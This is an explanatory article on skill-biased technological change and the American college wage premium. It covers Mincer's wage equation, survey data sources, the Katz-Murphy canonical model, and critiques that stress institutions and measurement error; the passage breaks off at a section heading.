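# Skill-biased technological change and the labour-market returns to cognitive, analytical and social skills

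## What a return to skill is and how economists measure it

Skill-biased technological change is technical change that raises employers' demand for skilled workers relative to less skilled ones. Economists took up the idea to explain why, from about 1980, the earnings of American college graduates rose relative to those of other workers even though the share of graduates in the workforce kept growing, which would ordinarily lower their relative pay. Many economists attributed the divergence to computers and then asked whether computers had made schooling in general, analytical ability, or skill in dealing with other people more valuable. Others doubt that technology was the main cause and point to weaker unions, a lower real minimum wage or faults in the statistics. The same theories now underlie forecasts of which skills artificial intelligence will make more or less valuable.

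The return to a skill is the percentage difference in pay associated with having more of that skill, other things equal. Estimates need careful interpretation because economists rarely observe the skill itself and disagree about which other things to hold equal.

### Skills, tasks, occupations and credentials

*Skills, Tasks and Technologies* (Acemoglu and Autor, 2010) defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces goods or services, and a skill as a worker's capability to perform tasks. Workers apply their skills to tasks in exchange for wages. An occupation is a bundle of tasks under one job title. A credential, such as a bachelor's degree, certifies that its holder completed a course of study.

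A bookkeeper's numeracy is a skill, adding up a column of payments is a task, bookkeeping is the occupation, and the diploma is the credential. When the firm buys accounting software, the bookkeeper no longer does the adding but is just as numerate, and may now spend the time checking the software's output or chasing late payers. The job title and the diploma stay the same. Acemoglu and Autor stress the distinction between skills and tasks because workers of a given skill can move between tasks when technology changes, and their pay then depends on what the new tasks are worth.

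Official statistics cover credentials and occupations well, but they seldom measure skills and capture tasks only indirectly. The most quoted "return to skill" is therefore a return to a credential. This is the college wage premium, the pay gap between workers with and without a college degree. A degree is a coarse measure of skill, since a petroleum engineer and a preschool teacher may both count as college-educated, while a master electrician without a degree does not.

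### The wage equation

The standard tool for estimating returns is an equation that the American economist Jacob Mincer popularised:

ln(w) = a + r·s + b₁·x + b₂·x² + e

Here w is a worker's pay, s is years of schooling, x is years of work experience, and e is everything else that affects pay. The coefficient r is the proportional rise in pay associated with one more year of schooling among people with equal experience. The equation includes both experience and its square because pay rises quickly early in a career and then levels off. Mincer used the logarithm of pay because the earnings paths of different schooling groups are nearly parallel on a logarithmic scale, so one equation can describe them all.

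Mincer (1974), in *The Human Capital Earnings Function*, fitted equations of this kind to the 1959 earnings of 28,678 white American men outside farming. When schooling was the only explanatory variable, each extra year of school was associated with 0.070 higher log earnings, and schooling explained under 7 per cent of the variation in earnings. Once he added experience, the coefficient on schooling rose to 0.107 and the share explained to 28.5 per cent. The coefficient rose because, among men of the same age, those with more schooling have had fewer years to gain experience, so leaving out experience understates the earnings difference associated with schooling. The experience terms imply that earnings grow by about 8 per cent a year at the start of a career and peak after about 34 years.

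Economists often call r the "rate of return to schooling", but Heckman, Lochner and Todd (2005), in *Earnings Functions, Rates of Return and Treatment Effects*, object to the name. A rate of return, as an investor would understand it, has to account for tuition, taxes and uncertainty about future pay, whereas the coefficient is a price, the rate at which market pay rises with schooling. Heckman, Lochner and Todd also tested the equation on six American censuses from 1940 to 1990 and rejected key predictions behind it. The simple version, in which each extra year of school raises log pay by the same amount, no longer fits. Acemoglu and Autor found that it held roughly for men in 1973, at about 0.07 a year, but that by 2009 the line had become much steeper beyond high school. This is one reason research on inequality usually uses the pay gap between graduates and others rather than a single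 coefficient per school year.

Ability is a harder problem. People who do well on tests tend to stay in school longer, and employers might have paid them more anyway, so part of r is a reward for ability they already had. Researchers who have test scores can add them to the equation. The coefficient on the score then estimates the return to cognitive skill, usually as the rise in pay for a score one standard deviation higher, which is roughly the distance from the median to the 84th percentile. The estimate is still an association, because people with high scores may differ from others in ways that tests don't measure.

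### Log points

Because the equation is in logarithms, economists publish pay gaps in logarithms too. A log point is a difference of 0.01 in the natural logarithm of pay. The percentage gap is the constant e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the logarithmic gap, minus one. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, puts the college wage premium for 2000 at 0.488, or 48.8 log points, in its yearly series *The college wage premium has stagnated in recent years*. Since e to the power 0.488 is 1.63, graduates earned about 63 per cent more than comparable workers without a degree.

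A gap of 5 log points is 5.1 per cent, so converting log points to percentages hardly matters for small gaps, but a gap of 68 log points is 97 per cent. Economists still use log gaps because they add up across years and are the same size whichever group is the base. If graduates earn 63 per cent more than others, the others earn 39 per cent less than graduates, but the gap is 48.8 log points either way.

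### Why a price cannot show what moved it

The relative supply of graduates is the amount of work they offer compared with what other workers offer. Relative demand is the ratio of graduates to others that employers would choose to hire at each pay gap. In a competitive market, the premium settles where the two are equal. It can rise because employers want more graduates or because fewer students finish college, and a chart of the premium looks the same in both cases. Mincer (1974) acknowledged this about his own equation in *Summary and Agenda*, the closing chapter of the same book, calling it a "reduced form" in which demand and supply jointly determine the result.

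Data on the relative number of graduates help explain changes in the premium. More graduates alone would push the premium down, so if both rise together, employers' demand for graduates must have grown too, at least where pay is free to follow the market. Both rose in the United States after 1980.

A flat premium is harder to interpret. In *What happened to the college wage premium?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, McKay (2025) reports that people with at least a bachelor's degree made up 31 per cent of the American labour force in 2000 and 45 per cent in January 2025, while the premium barely moved. Demand for graduates presumably kept growing. To work out by how much, economists need to know how far the extra graduates would have lowered the premium had demand stood still. That depends on how readily employers swap graduates for other workers when relative pay changes,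 which economists call the elasticity of substitution. Surveys don't record it, so economists have to estimate it with a model, and different estimates imply different growth in demand over time.

During the Vietnam War, young American men could often defer military service by enrolling in college, so enrolment rose for reasons that had little to do with graduates' earnings. A fall in the college wage premium after such an episode is better evidence about the effect of the supply of graduates than a fall in an ordinary decade.

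### Where the numbers come from

Most American estimates of the premium rest on the Current Population Survey, a government survey that interviews tens of thousands of households every month. Its March supplement, now called the Annual Social and Economic Supplement, records people's earnings over the previous calendar year, and Acemoglu and Autor use it for a series that starts in 1963. Analysts must calculate hourly wages from it by dividing annual pay by the weeks and hours that respondents recall, often imprecisely. The May surveys of the 1970s, and the monthly files that replaced them in 1979, record what people earn at the time of the interview. They measure hourly wages better, but they begin only in 1973, and many people decline to answer the earnings questions. Non-response rose from 15.3 per cent in 1993 to 31 per cent by 2001, after a redesign of the questionnaire. Both sets of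 data also cut off very high earnings to protect privacy, so they measure the top of the distribution poorly.

The Current Population Survey contains no test scores, so economists who need them turn to two surveys that have followed the same people from youth into working life. The first, the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979, covers people born between 1957 and 1964. In 1980 the Department of Defense wanted up-to-date norms for its enlistment test, the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery, and paid the survey's members 50 dollars each to take it. According to the National Longitudinal Surveys' *Aptitude, Achievement & Intelligence Scores*, 11,914 of them took it, 94 per cent of the sample. The battery has ten parts, including tests of car repair and electronics. Economists mostly use a composite of the parts on arithmetic reasoning, mathematics, vocabulary and reading, called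 the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT), which the military treats as a general measure of trainability. In this field, "cognitive skill" very often means the AFQT score.

A later survey, the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1997, did the same for people born between 1980 and 1984. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook chapter *The NLSY97* gives its original size as 8,984. Of these, 7,127 people, or 79.3 per cent, took the test, according to the National Longitudinal Surveys' *Administration of the CAT-ASVAB*. They took it on a computer that set harder or easier questions depending on their previous answers, and they were younger than the first group had been. Raw scores from 1980 and 1997 are therefore not comparable, and economists must put them on a common scale before comparing the returns to cognitive skill in the two generations. AFQT scores also reflect the schooling people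 had received by the day of the test, so they do not isolate inborn ability.

None of these surveys describes in any detail what people do at work, so researchers have used official job descriptions. The Department of Labor published the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* from the late 1930s. Its analysts rated thousands of jobs on requirements such as mathematics, finger dexterity and dealing with people. In the late 1990s the department replaced it with an online database, O*NET, which relies heavily on questionnaires filled in by workers. Economists attach these ratings to the occupations that people report in censuses and surveys to estimate how much analytical, manual or social work the economy contains. The method gives everyone in an occupation the same score. It also misses much of the change within jobs between rounds of ratings, which is a serious gap in research on how technology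 changes jobs.

### The course of the college premium

*Beyond the Race between Education and Technology* (Katz, 2025) traces the American premium back to 1914. It narrowed through the two world wars, recovered in the 1950s and 1960s, and dipped in the 1970s as a large wave of graduates entered work. Acemoglu and Autor date the notable part of that dip to between 1971 and 1978. The dip was deep enough for the economist Richard Freeman to argue in *The Overeducated American* (1976) that sending more high school graduates to college brought society a net loss, though he also expected the glut to pass.

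The premium began to rise at the end of the decade. In the figures McKay gives, a worker with a college degree earned about 39 per cent more than one with a high school diploma in 1980 and 79 per cent more in 2000. EPI's yearly series shows a smaller rise, from 36 to 63 per cent. In that series, the premium rose by 12.8 log points in the 1980s, 5.4 in the 1990s, 2.5 in the 2000s and less than one between 2010 and 2022. Most of the increase that skill-biased change is meant to explain therefore happened before the internet was in common use.

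Economists disagree about when the higher education wage premium stopped rising. McKay describes it as flat since 2000. Valletta (2016), in *Recent Flattening in the Higher Education Wage Premium*, found that its growth slowed progressively after the 1980s and that the gap was essentially unchanged between 2010 and 2015. Katz describes it as rising until 2015 and flat since then. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because growth slowed gradually and no single year clearly marks the end, but the phrase "since the premium stopped rising" can refer to different years depending on the writer.

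A skill premium is a ratio, so it can also widen when the earnings of less-skilled workers fall. Acemoglu and Autor found that the real earnings of American men with only a high school diploma fell by 12 log points between 1979 and 1992. Men with exactly a four-year degree gained only 13 log points from 1979 to 2008, while people with postgraduate degrees did much better. A good part of the rise in men's return to college therefore came from falling pay among men who had not gone.

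### Why published figures disagree

Careful estimates of the premium for the same year can differ widely. In 2008 the premium was 97 per cent in Acemoglu and Autor's series and 65 per cent in EPI's.

| Series | Groups | Pay | Held constant | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Autor | College graduates, including those with higher degrees, and high school graduates | Weekly, full-time and full-year | Mix of sex, schooling and experience | 97% (2008) |
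| EPI | Workers with and without a college degree | Hourly | Age, sex, race, marital status and state | 65% (2008), 67% (2023) |
| Bengali and colleagues, adjusted | Exactly a college degree and exactly a high school diploma | Weekly, full-time | Age and race | 71% (2023) |
| Bengali and colleagues, raw | As above | As above | Nothing | 75% (2023) |

The choice of groups probably matters most. Counting people with postgraduate degrees as college graduates widens the gap by raising graduates' measured pay. EPI's lower group includes people who attended college without finishing a degree, which narrows the gap because they tend to earn more than people who stopped at high school. Using weekly rather than hourly pay widens it if graduates work longer hours. Comparing workers within the same state removes some of the advantage that graduates get from living where everyone's wages are high. Adjusting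 for personal characteristics can make little difference. Bengali, Valletta and Zhao (2025), in *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium*, found a gap of 75 per cent in the raw data for 2023 and 71 per cent after accounting for age and race.

Differences in level between data sources are harmless if a writer compares like with like over time, but the choice of data occasionally changes the direction of the trend. Bengali and colleagues (2025) found that the gap had widened slightly since the pandemic. An overlapping team at the San Francisco Fed, Bengali, Sander and colleagues (2023), had reported a notable decline in *Falling College Wage Premiums by Race and Ethnicity*, because high school graduates' pay had started rising faster. The 2025 finding also conflicts with work by Autor, Dube and McGrew, who found faster gains for less educated workers. Bengali and colleagues tentatively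 suggest that weekly pay calculated from annual earnings may behave differently from the hourly wages that people report each month. EPI's hourly series held steady through the pandemic, at 0.520 in 2020 and 0.521 in 2022, before slipping to 0.510 in 2023.

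## The view that technology raised demand for educated workers faster than schools supplied them

The most influential explanation of the American college premium is that it results from a race between education and technology. New technology raises employers' demand for educated workers at a fairly steady pace, while the pace at which schools and colleges add to the supply varies between generations. The premium falls when the supply of graduates grows faster than demand and rises when it grows more slowly, even if technology advances no faster than before. On this view, pay gaps widened after 1980 mainly because educational expansion slowed while demand kept growing.

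Economists usually trace the idea to the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, particularly his *Substitution of Graduate by Other Labour* (1974). A year earlier, Tinbergen (1973) had matched workers with different amounts of schooling to jobs in a simple model and calculated that doubling the number of people with secondary and higher education would roughly halve income differences.

The argument is attractive because it can explain both rises and falls in the wage premium for educated workers by changes in the pace of schooling alone. A theory designed to explain the 1980s, such as one that blames the decade's trade deficits, needs another cause to explain why the premium fell in the 1970s.

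### The two-group model

The formal version, which economists call the canonical model, divides all workers into two groups, college and high school. In the form that Katz uses, the economy's output Q is

Q = [α(aC)^ρ + (1 − α)(bH)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

C and H are the quantities of college and high school labour, a and b measure the productivity of each, and α is the share of work activities that goes to college workers. The exponent ρ determines how easily employers can substitute one kind of labour for the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is 1.4, a 1 per cent rise in graduates' relative pay leads employers to cut their relative use of graduates by about 1.4 per cent.

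In a competitive market, each group earns its marginal product, which is the extra output from one more unit of its labour. Differentiating Q gives

college wage = α · a^ρ · C^(ρ−1) · Q^(1−ρ)

high school wage = (1 − α) · b^ρ · H^(ρ−1) · Q^(1−ρ)

Dividing the college wage by the high school wage removes Q. Taking logarithms and replacing ρ with 1 − 1/σ then gives the premium equation:

ln(college wage / high school wage) = (1/σ) · [D − ln(C/H)]

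where D = σ · ln(α/(1 − α)) + (σ − 1) · ln(a/b)

D, the relative demand for college labour, is the logarithm of the ratio of college to high school labour that employers would choose if both cost the same, since the premium is zero when ln(C/H) equals D. In this model, skill-biased technological change is whatever raises D. Technology can raise D by moving work activities from high school to college workers, which raises α, or by making college labour relatively more productive, which raises a/b. Higher relative productivity increases the demand for graduates only if σ is above one. If σ is below one, employers respond to more productive graduates mainly by employing fewer of them.

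For changes over time the equation reduces to one line:

growth of the premium = (growth of demand − growth of supply) / σ

When the elasticity of substitution between graduates and other workers is high, an imbalance between supply and demand has less effect on their relative pay. Employers switch readily between the two groups, so a small change in relative pay is enough for them to absorb extra graduates.

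### The estimate for 1963 to 1987

Katz and Murphy (1992), in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987*, fitted this equation to 25 consecutive March surveys covering about 1.4 million workers. They sorted the workers into 320 groups by sex, schooling and experience, and held the mix of groups constant when calculating the premium so that a younger or more female workforce would not change it. They measured supply in hours worked, weighted by each group's average relative pay. They divided workers who fitted neither the high school nor the college graduate category between the two, based on how their wages had moved in the past. A worker with some college counted as 0.69 of a high school graduate and 0.29 of a college graduate.

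Before estimating the model, Katz and Murphy tested whether changes in supply alone could explain the changes in pay. If demand had been constant, the groups that grew fastest should have lost pay relative to the others. Comparisons between five-year periods up to about 1980 mostly fitted this prediction, but in every comparison involving the mid-1980s, the groups that had grown fastest tended to gain the most in pay. Katz and Murphy then removed each group's steady trend in pay and numbers, to allow for demand that grew smoothly. This raised the number of comparisons that fitted from five to eight out of ten. One of the two exceptions compared 1985 with 1980, which suggested to them that demand for women and educated workers had grown somewhat faster in the 1980s.

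Their figures for each period show why variations in supply looked like a promising explanation. All are in log points, and the last column is the difference between the two groups' wage growth.

| Period | Growth in graduates' share of labour supply | Change in graduates' pay relative to high school graduates |
|---|---|---|
| 1963–1971 | 17.8 | +8.8 |
| 1971–1979 | 24.1 | −11.5 |
| 1979–1987 | 15.6 | +11.7 |

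Graduates' share grew fastest in the years when their relative pay fell, and slowest in the years when it rose most. With a straight line through time standing in for D, the regression gave

ln(college wage / high school wage) = −0.709 · ln(C/H) + 0.033 · year + constant

The supply coefficient is an estimate of −1/σ, so the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1/0.709, or about 1.4. A 10 per cent increase in the relative supply of graduates lowers their relative pay by about 7 per cent. The trend term implies that the premium would have risen by 3.3 log points a year if relative supply had stayed constant. Because the equation divides demand growth by σ, this implies that relative demand grew by about 4.7 log points a year.

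The equation accounted for 52 per cent of the variation in the premium and fit the data poorly from the late 1970s to the early 1980s. The standard error on the supply coefficient was 0.150, so a range of two standard errors either side of the estimate covers elasticities from about 1 to 2.4. Katz and Murphy were "somewhat skeptical" of an elasticity estimated from 25 yearly observations, each of which depends on the one before.

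### How a slowdown in schooling raises the premium

If demand for graduates grows by 3.9 log points a year, supply grows by 3.1, and the elasticity is 1.4, the premium rises by (3.9 − 3.1)/1.4, or about 0.6 log points a year. If supply growth slows to 2.1 and demand growth doesn't change, the premium rises by (3.9 − 2.1)/1.4, or about 1.3 log points a year. Over twenty years, the premium rises by 26 log points with the slower supply growth, compared with 11 with the faster, even though the pace of technology is the same.

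Economists who work backwards from the same two episodes, with premium growth of 0.6 and then 1.3 log points a year, infer a very different history of demand for each elasticity:

| Assumed elasticity | Implied demand growth before supply slows | Implied demand growth after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| 1.4 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 7.2 |

With an elasticity of 1.4, the slowdown in schooling accounts for the whole acceleration in the premium. With an elasticity of 4, supply matters much less, so demand must have accelerated sharply. Katz and Murphy repeated this calculation on their actual data with elasticities of 0.5, 1.41 and 4. Low values implied fairly steady growth in demand, while moderate and high values implied that demand growth slowed in the 1970s and sped up greatly in the 1980s. The claim that schooling rather than technology explains the timing of the acceleration in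 the premium therefore depends on an elasticity near the bottom of the plausible range.

### A century of schooling

A longer record provides more variation in the supply of educated workers. Goldin and Katz (2007, *The Race between Education and Technology*, later a chapter of their book of the same name) assembled wage premiums for education from 1915 to 2005, using an unusually detailed Iowa state census for 1915. By 2005 the college premium had risen back to its 1915 level.

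Goldin and Katz attribute the premium's fall before 1950 mainly to the high school movement, a wave of school building and enrolment that began around 1910 and reached most American towns. The economist Paul Douglas had offered another explanation at the time. He wrote that clerks in the 1890s had been almost a "non-competing group", protected by the scarcity of people with enough schooling to do their work. Their advantage was disappearing by the 1920s, partly, he thought, because office machines had made clerical work less skilled. But Goldin and Katz found that earnings had fallen almost as much in the white-collar occupations that saw little technical change, which points to the growing supply of educated workers instead. They also found that the fall in immigration, which Douglas thought had raised the pay of the less educated, mattered less than schooling did.

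Growth in schooling then slowed. Katz reports that Americans born in 1876 had completed an average of 7.3 years of school by age 30, and those born in 1951 had completed 13.2, a gain of nearly 0.8 years a decade. Between the 1951 and 1993 cohorts, the gain was only 0.27 years a decade. People born in 1951 turned 30 in 1981, so the cohorts with smaller gains began to make up most of the new prime-age workers just as the premium began to rise sharply.

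Katz's remarks update *Extending the Race between Education and Technology* (2020), which he wrote with David Autor and Claudia Goldin and which used data up to 2017. Comparing the years since 1980 with 1939 to 1979, Katz attributes three-quarters of the faster rise in the premium to slower growth in supply and one-quarter to faster growth in demand. That split depends on the estimated elasticity, as the example above showed, and on the year chosen to separate the two periods. The 1970s had the largest surge of graduates in the postwar record, so including that decade in the baseline makes supply growth in any later period look slow.

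The model can explain only wage inequality between education groups, which has accounted for a smaller share of the rise in inequality since 2000. Katz estimates that rising returns to education account for 75 per cent of the increase in American wage inequality between 1980 and 2000, but only 33 per cent between 2000 and 2023. Much of the rest comes from widening pay differences among graduates, especially at the very top, which a model with one kind of graduate cannot explain. Katz and Murphy had found a similar problem decades earlier. Pay differences among people of the same sex, schooling and experience began to widen in the early 1970s, while the college premium was falling, and they concluded that the two trends were at least partly distinct.

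The model also now predicts the college premium poorly. Katz finds that it predicts a higher premium in the 2020s than surveys show, and that the gap is widest after the pandemic. He suggests remote work, AI, tight labour markets and inflation as possible reasons, without choosing among them. McKay infers from a similar overprediction that employers have become more willing to substitute between college and non-college workers. Bengali and colleagues attribute the premium's stagnation mainly to slower skill-biased technological change.

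### Why economists read the demand shift as technology

D rises whenever employers want to hire more graduates at given wages, whatever the reason, so those who attribute its rise to technology rely on evidence from outside the premium equation.

The most important evidence is that graduates' share of employment rose within industries even as graduates became more expensive. Katz and Murphy found this rise in almost every one of the roughly 50 industries in their data, both from 1963 to 1987 and during the 1980s alone. If industries had not changed their methods, and demand for graduates had grown only because industries that employ many of them, such as finance and professional services, had expanded, the higher cost should have led every industry to employ a smaller share of graduates. The share rose instead, so firms must have changed how they used labour. Katz adds that other researchers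 found the same shift towards graduates inside individual plants.

This finding also limits how much foreign trade can explain. Imports of clothing or steel shrink industries that employ many less educated workers, but they don't by themselves give a bank or a hospital a reason to hire relatively more graduates. Katz and Murphy estimated the effect of trade from the labour that would have been needed to make net imports at home. Between 1979 and 1985, they found, trade lowered the relative demand for men without a high school diploma by 0.6 to 1.5 per cent, depending on whether they assumed that imports displaced all workers or only production workers. For women without a diploma, many of whom worked in textiles and clothing, the fall was 2.2 to 4 per cent. These losses are small compared with the growth in the supply of graduates over the same years. Trade can also raise the relative demand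 for graduates within an industry, when a firm sends its assembly work abroad and keeps its designers, and Katz and Murphy list such outsourcing among the possible causes of upgrading.

A second body of evidence concerns capital-skill complementarity, the tendency of machinery and educated labour to raise each other's value. Hebbink (1991), in *Employment by level of education and production factor substitutability*, estimated demand equations across industries and found that capital and highly educated workers were complements, and that cheaper capital reduced the employment of unskilled workers. Krusell, Ohanian, Ríos-Rull and Violante (2000) applied the idea to the whole American economy. They replaced the time trend with the stock of equipment, whose quality-adjusted price had been falling steeply. They estimated the elasticity of substitution at about 1.67 between equipment and unskilled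 labour, and about 0.67 between equipment and skilled labour. Cheaper equipment thus displaced unskilled workers and raised the demand for skilled ones, and the growth of equipment could account for most of the movement in the skill premium over three decades. Because the equipment stock also trends upwards, the estimates have some of the same statistical weaknesses as those based on a linear time trend, but they link the demand shift to something measurable.

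The Norwegian broadband study on Katz's list comes closer to an experiment. In the 2000s Norway's government funded broadband access in stages because money was limited, so some municipalities got it years before others. Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad (2015) used the difference in timing to compare workers and firms with earlier and later access. Where broadband spread, skilled workers became more productive and their labour-market prospects improved, while unskilled workers' prospects worsened. The staggered timing makes it hard to attribute the pattern to unions, trade or national wage policy, which changed for every municipality at once. The result covers one technology in one small, rich country, so it supports the direction of the effect that the model assumes but is weak evidence of its size in America after 1980.

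This argument assumes that the premium tracks the market price of a fixed amount of skill. The premium could also rise because graduates had become more skilled relative to everyone else. Katz and Murphy tested this by following the same birth cohorts over time, since few people change their level of schooling after their twenties. The premium moved in much the same way within cohorts as it did overall, so they concluded that the price had changed. By contrast, Fonseca, Lalé and colleagues (2025), in *The College Premium Rollercoaster and the Rebound of Lifetime Wage Growth*, use a model of American workers between 1940 and 2020 that includes on-the-job training. They conclude that changes in how much effective labour workers supply drive the premium more than changes in the price of skill do. Katz and Murphy's test does not settle the matter, because it can't hold fixed what members of a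 cohort learn at work.

### What the trend line contains

Katz and Murphy's premium equation uses a linear time trend in place of a measure of technology, so the trend captures every influence on the premium other than the number of graduates. To explain part of the trend, they measured how employment had shifted among 150 combinations of industry and occupation. Those shifts favoured graduates and accounted for about a third of the growth in demand that the model implied. The rest occurred within the 150 combinations, where they could not observe its cause, though they thought the spread of computers was a likely one.

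Francis (2026), in *Specification Searching in the Race between Education and Technology*, argues that the model's fit depends almost entirely on its assumed trend line in demand. He rebuilt the data to 2023 and tested successive versions of the model on years not used to estimate them. The 1992 version, fitted to 1963 to 1987, forecast a much larger rise in the college wage premium by 2005 than occurred, as Autor, Katz and Kearney had already found in 2008. They changed the model to let demand growth slow after 1992, but that version's predictions were far off when Francis extended it back to 1914. Goldin and Katz's preferred equation, which has further changes in trend and a separate adjustment for 1949, forecast a surge after 2005 that did not occur.

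Francis scores the last failure as by far the worst, but he measures errors relative to how much the premium varied in the test years, and it hardly varied between 2006 and 2023. A modest error can therefore look enormous. It matters more that both forward forecasts were too high. Each time, demand had seemed to grow steadily until the estimates ended, but fitting the next two decades required slower growth.

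The elasticity estimate is no more certain. When Francis's replication fits one unbroken trend to data from 1963 to 2005, the supply coefficient is −0.37, which implies an elasticity of 2.7. Allowing the trend to bend in 1992 brings the coefficient back to −0.64 and the elasticity to about 1.6. The model's estimate of schooling's effect therefore depends on when the economist allows demand growth to change pace, and the model provides no basis for choosing that date.

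Francis also objects that Goldin and Katz describe technology's demand for skill as steady across the century, although their preferred equation has relative demand for college workers growing by 1.5 per cent a year from 1914 to 1959 and by 4.4 per cent from 1959 to 1992. Katz's partial answer is that the rapid growth in demand was for high school graduates before the Second World War, when they ran the offices and the more complex machines, and for college graduates afterwards. This preserves the idea of a steady demand for education in general, but it means that the boundary between "skilled" and "unskilled" changes from one period to another.

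Francis's statistical objection is harder to answer. Two series that both drift upwards can appear closely related when neither affects the other, a problem called spurious regression. His tests find no reliable long-run link between the premium and the relative supply of graduates from 1963 to 2023. When he relates yearly changes in the two, the coefficient is −0.05, with a standard error of 0.08, far from the 1992 estimate of −0.7. Survey noise, which is large relative to yearly changes and pushes such estimates towards zero, could explain some of the gap. Employers may also take years to respond to a change in the workforce. Francis grants that the long-run tests often miss real relationships in samples this short. His results weaken the case for any particular elasticity more than they show that supply has no effect.

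The residual is also harder to attribute to technology when it changes sign. *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) uses the same accounting and finds that relative demand for graduates fell between 2022 and 2026. The trend can also include the effects of weaker unions and a lower real minimum wage. Katz notes that the model shows a smaller slowdown in demand since the 1990s when it includes the minimum wage.

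The canonical model has most trouble explaining why real pay fell after 1979 among men who stopped at high school. In the high school wage equation, technology that makes college graduates more productive raises total output Q, which also raises high school pay, so both groups gain even as the gap between them widens. For high school pay to fall, α has to rise by enough to outweigh that gain, which means that technology must shift work from high school workers to college graduates. The model allows for this shift but doesn't explain which activities move, or why computers take over some kinds of work but not others.

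## The view that institutions and measurement explain much of the change

Changes in labour-market institutions, which the canonical model leaves out, may have contributed to the fall in real pay after 1979 among American men who stopped at high school. The federal minimum wage is set in dollars, and Congress left it unchanged for most of the 1980s while prices rose. Its real value went through its longest sustained fall in four decades, as Lee (1999) points out, and reached its lowest level since the 1950s. Trade unions, which had bargained for many workers without degrees, lost members over the same years. Economists who stress these institutions doubt that computers were the main cause of the fall in pay, and some also think the surveys exaggerate the growth in pay inequality.

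### The objection from timing

Card and DiNardo (2002), in *Skill-Biased Technological Change and Rising Wage Inequality*, argued that inequality rose at the wrong time for technology to be the main cause. It surged in the early 1980s and then stabilised, although computers kept getting cheaper and better throughout the 1990s. They concluded that the surge was a one-off and that the falling real minimum wage explained much of it. David Howell had made a similar point in 1994, noting that the largest increase in inequality came between 1979 and 1982, well before personal computers had changed most workplaces.

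Defenders of the canonical model can explain the 1970s, when a large increase in the supply of graduates held the premium down, but the same argument fails for the 1990s. The premium rose much less in that decade than in the 1980s, even though the relative supply of graduates grew about as fast.

Card and DiNardo also looked at pay gaps between men and women and between black and white workers. If technology raised the price of skill in general, and part of these gaps reflects differences in skill that surveys miss, both should have widened. Instead, the racial gap was roughly stable in the 1980s and 1990s, and the gender gap narrowed substantially. The gender gap is weaker evidence against the technology explanation, because women were spending more of their adult lives in paid work and the extra experience could have outweighed a higher price for skill. The minimum wage explanation also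 has difficulty with the narrowing gender gap, because more women than men earn close to the minimum. According to *The Minimum Wage and Inequality Between Groups* (2025), the decline in the minimum wage in the 1980s slowed the narrowing of pay gaps by sex, race and ethnicity. Whichever explanation is right, something else must have been narrowing the gender gap.

### Pay differences among similar workers

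Schooling and experience explain about a third of the variance in American wages. Most of the remainder is residual inequality, the spread of pay among workers of the same sex, schooling and experience. In 1993 Juhn, Murphy and Pierce found that residual inequality had grown steadily through the 1970s and 1980s. They interpreted this as a rising price for skills that surveys don't record, such as ability or effort, and later economists took it as evidence of skill-biased technological change.

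Lemieux (2006), in *Increasing Residual Wage Inequality*, objected that a rising price is only one of three possible causes. Suppose that a worker's residual pay is p·e + v, where e is unrecorded skill, p is its price and v is error in the reported wage. Then

variance of residual pay = p² · variance of e + variance of v

The total rises if p rises, but also if unrecorded skill becomes more spread out or if people report their wages less accurately.

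Unrecorded skill probably did become more spread out, because the workforce became older and better educated, and pay varies more among such workers. In the 2005 draft of his paper, Lemieux reports a variance of about 0.10 among male high school dropouts in their first ten years of work, compared with about 0.40 among men with postgraduate degrees and more than 30 years of experience. This change in the workforce raises residual inequality even if pay doesn't become more unequal within any group.

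Lemieux removes this effect by reweighting the data so that the later workforce has the same mix of ages and schooling as the earlier one. A hypothetical workforce with two groups shows how this works.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates' share of workers | 25% | 45% |
| Variance of pay among non-graduates | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Variance of pay among graduates | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Residual variance, actual shares | 0.175 | 0.213 |
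| Residual variance, earlier shares in both years | 0.175 | 0.185 |
| Residual variance, later shares in both years | 0.195 | 0.213 |

The actual figure for the later year is 0.55 × 0.15 + 0.45 × 0.29 = 0.213, a rise of 0.038. With the earlier shares it would be 0.75 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.29 = 0.185, a rise of 0.010. The remaining 0.028 comes from the larger share of graduates. Using the later shares in both years gives a rise of 0.018, because this puts more weight on graduates, whose pay became more unequal.

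A researcher using survey data can get the same result by counting each graduate in the later year as 25/45, or 0.56, of a worker and each non-graduate as 75/55, or 1.36. With many ages and levels of schooling, some groups contain too few people for this to work. Lemieux therefore pools the two years, estimates the probability P that a person of a given age and schooling comes from the later year, and multiplies that person's weight by (1 − P)/P. In the example, if both samples are the same size, P is 45/70 for a graduate, and the formula again gives 0.56.

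Between 1973–75 and 2000–02, the residual variance of men's wages rose by 0.041, but it would have risen by only 0.012 if the composition of the workforce had stayed as it was in 1973–75. For women the figures were 0.047 and 0.012. With the 2003 workforce as the base, changes in composition still explain about half of the growth among men and a third among women from 1973 to 2003. On either base, the remaining growth took place entirely in the 1980s. Lemieux has to assume that the spread of unrecorded skill within each group stayed constant, and that a change in the mix of workers doesn't alter what their skills are worth, whereas in the canonical model it does.

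Reporting errors add to the problem. Most research on residual inequality used hourly wages calculated from the March survey. About 60 per cent of workers are on hourly rates, which the monthly surveys record directly. Lemieux matched people who had answered both. Among hourly-paid men, the variance of pay was 0.064 higher in the March data, about a third of its average level in the monthly data. Among other workers there was no systematic difference. As hourly pay became more common, the March figures became noisier, so some of the growth in inequality they show did not occur. The monthly series is also flawed, because non-response jumped after the 1994 redesign, which is when the two series diverge sharply.

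Katz and Murphy found that pay differences among similar workers, or residual inequality, widened in the 1970s while the college premium fell. If Lemieux is right, this puzzle largely disappears, because in the monthly data residual inequality was stable in the 1970s and rose in the 1980s, when the premium also rose. But the canonical model tries to explain the variance between groups with different schooling and experience, which includes the college premium and grew much more than the reweighted residual variance. Lemieux's result therefore weakens one argument for the technology explanation but does not explain the premium.

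### Whether occupations carry the effect

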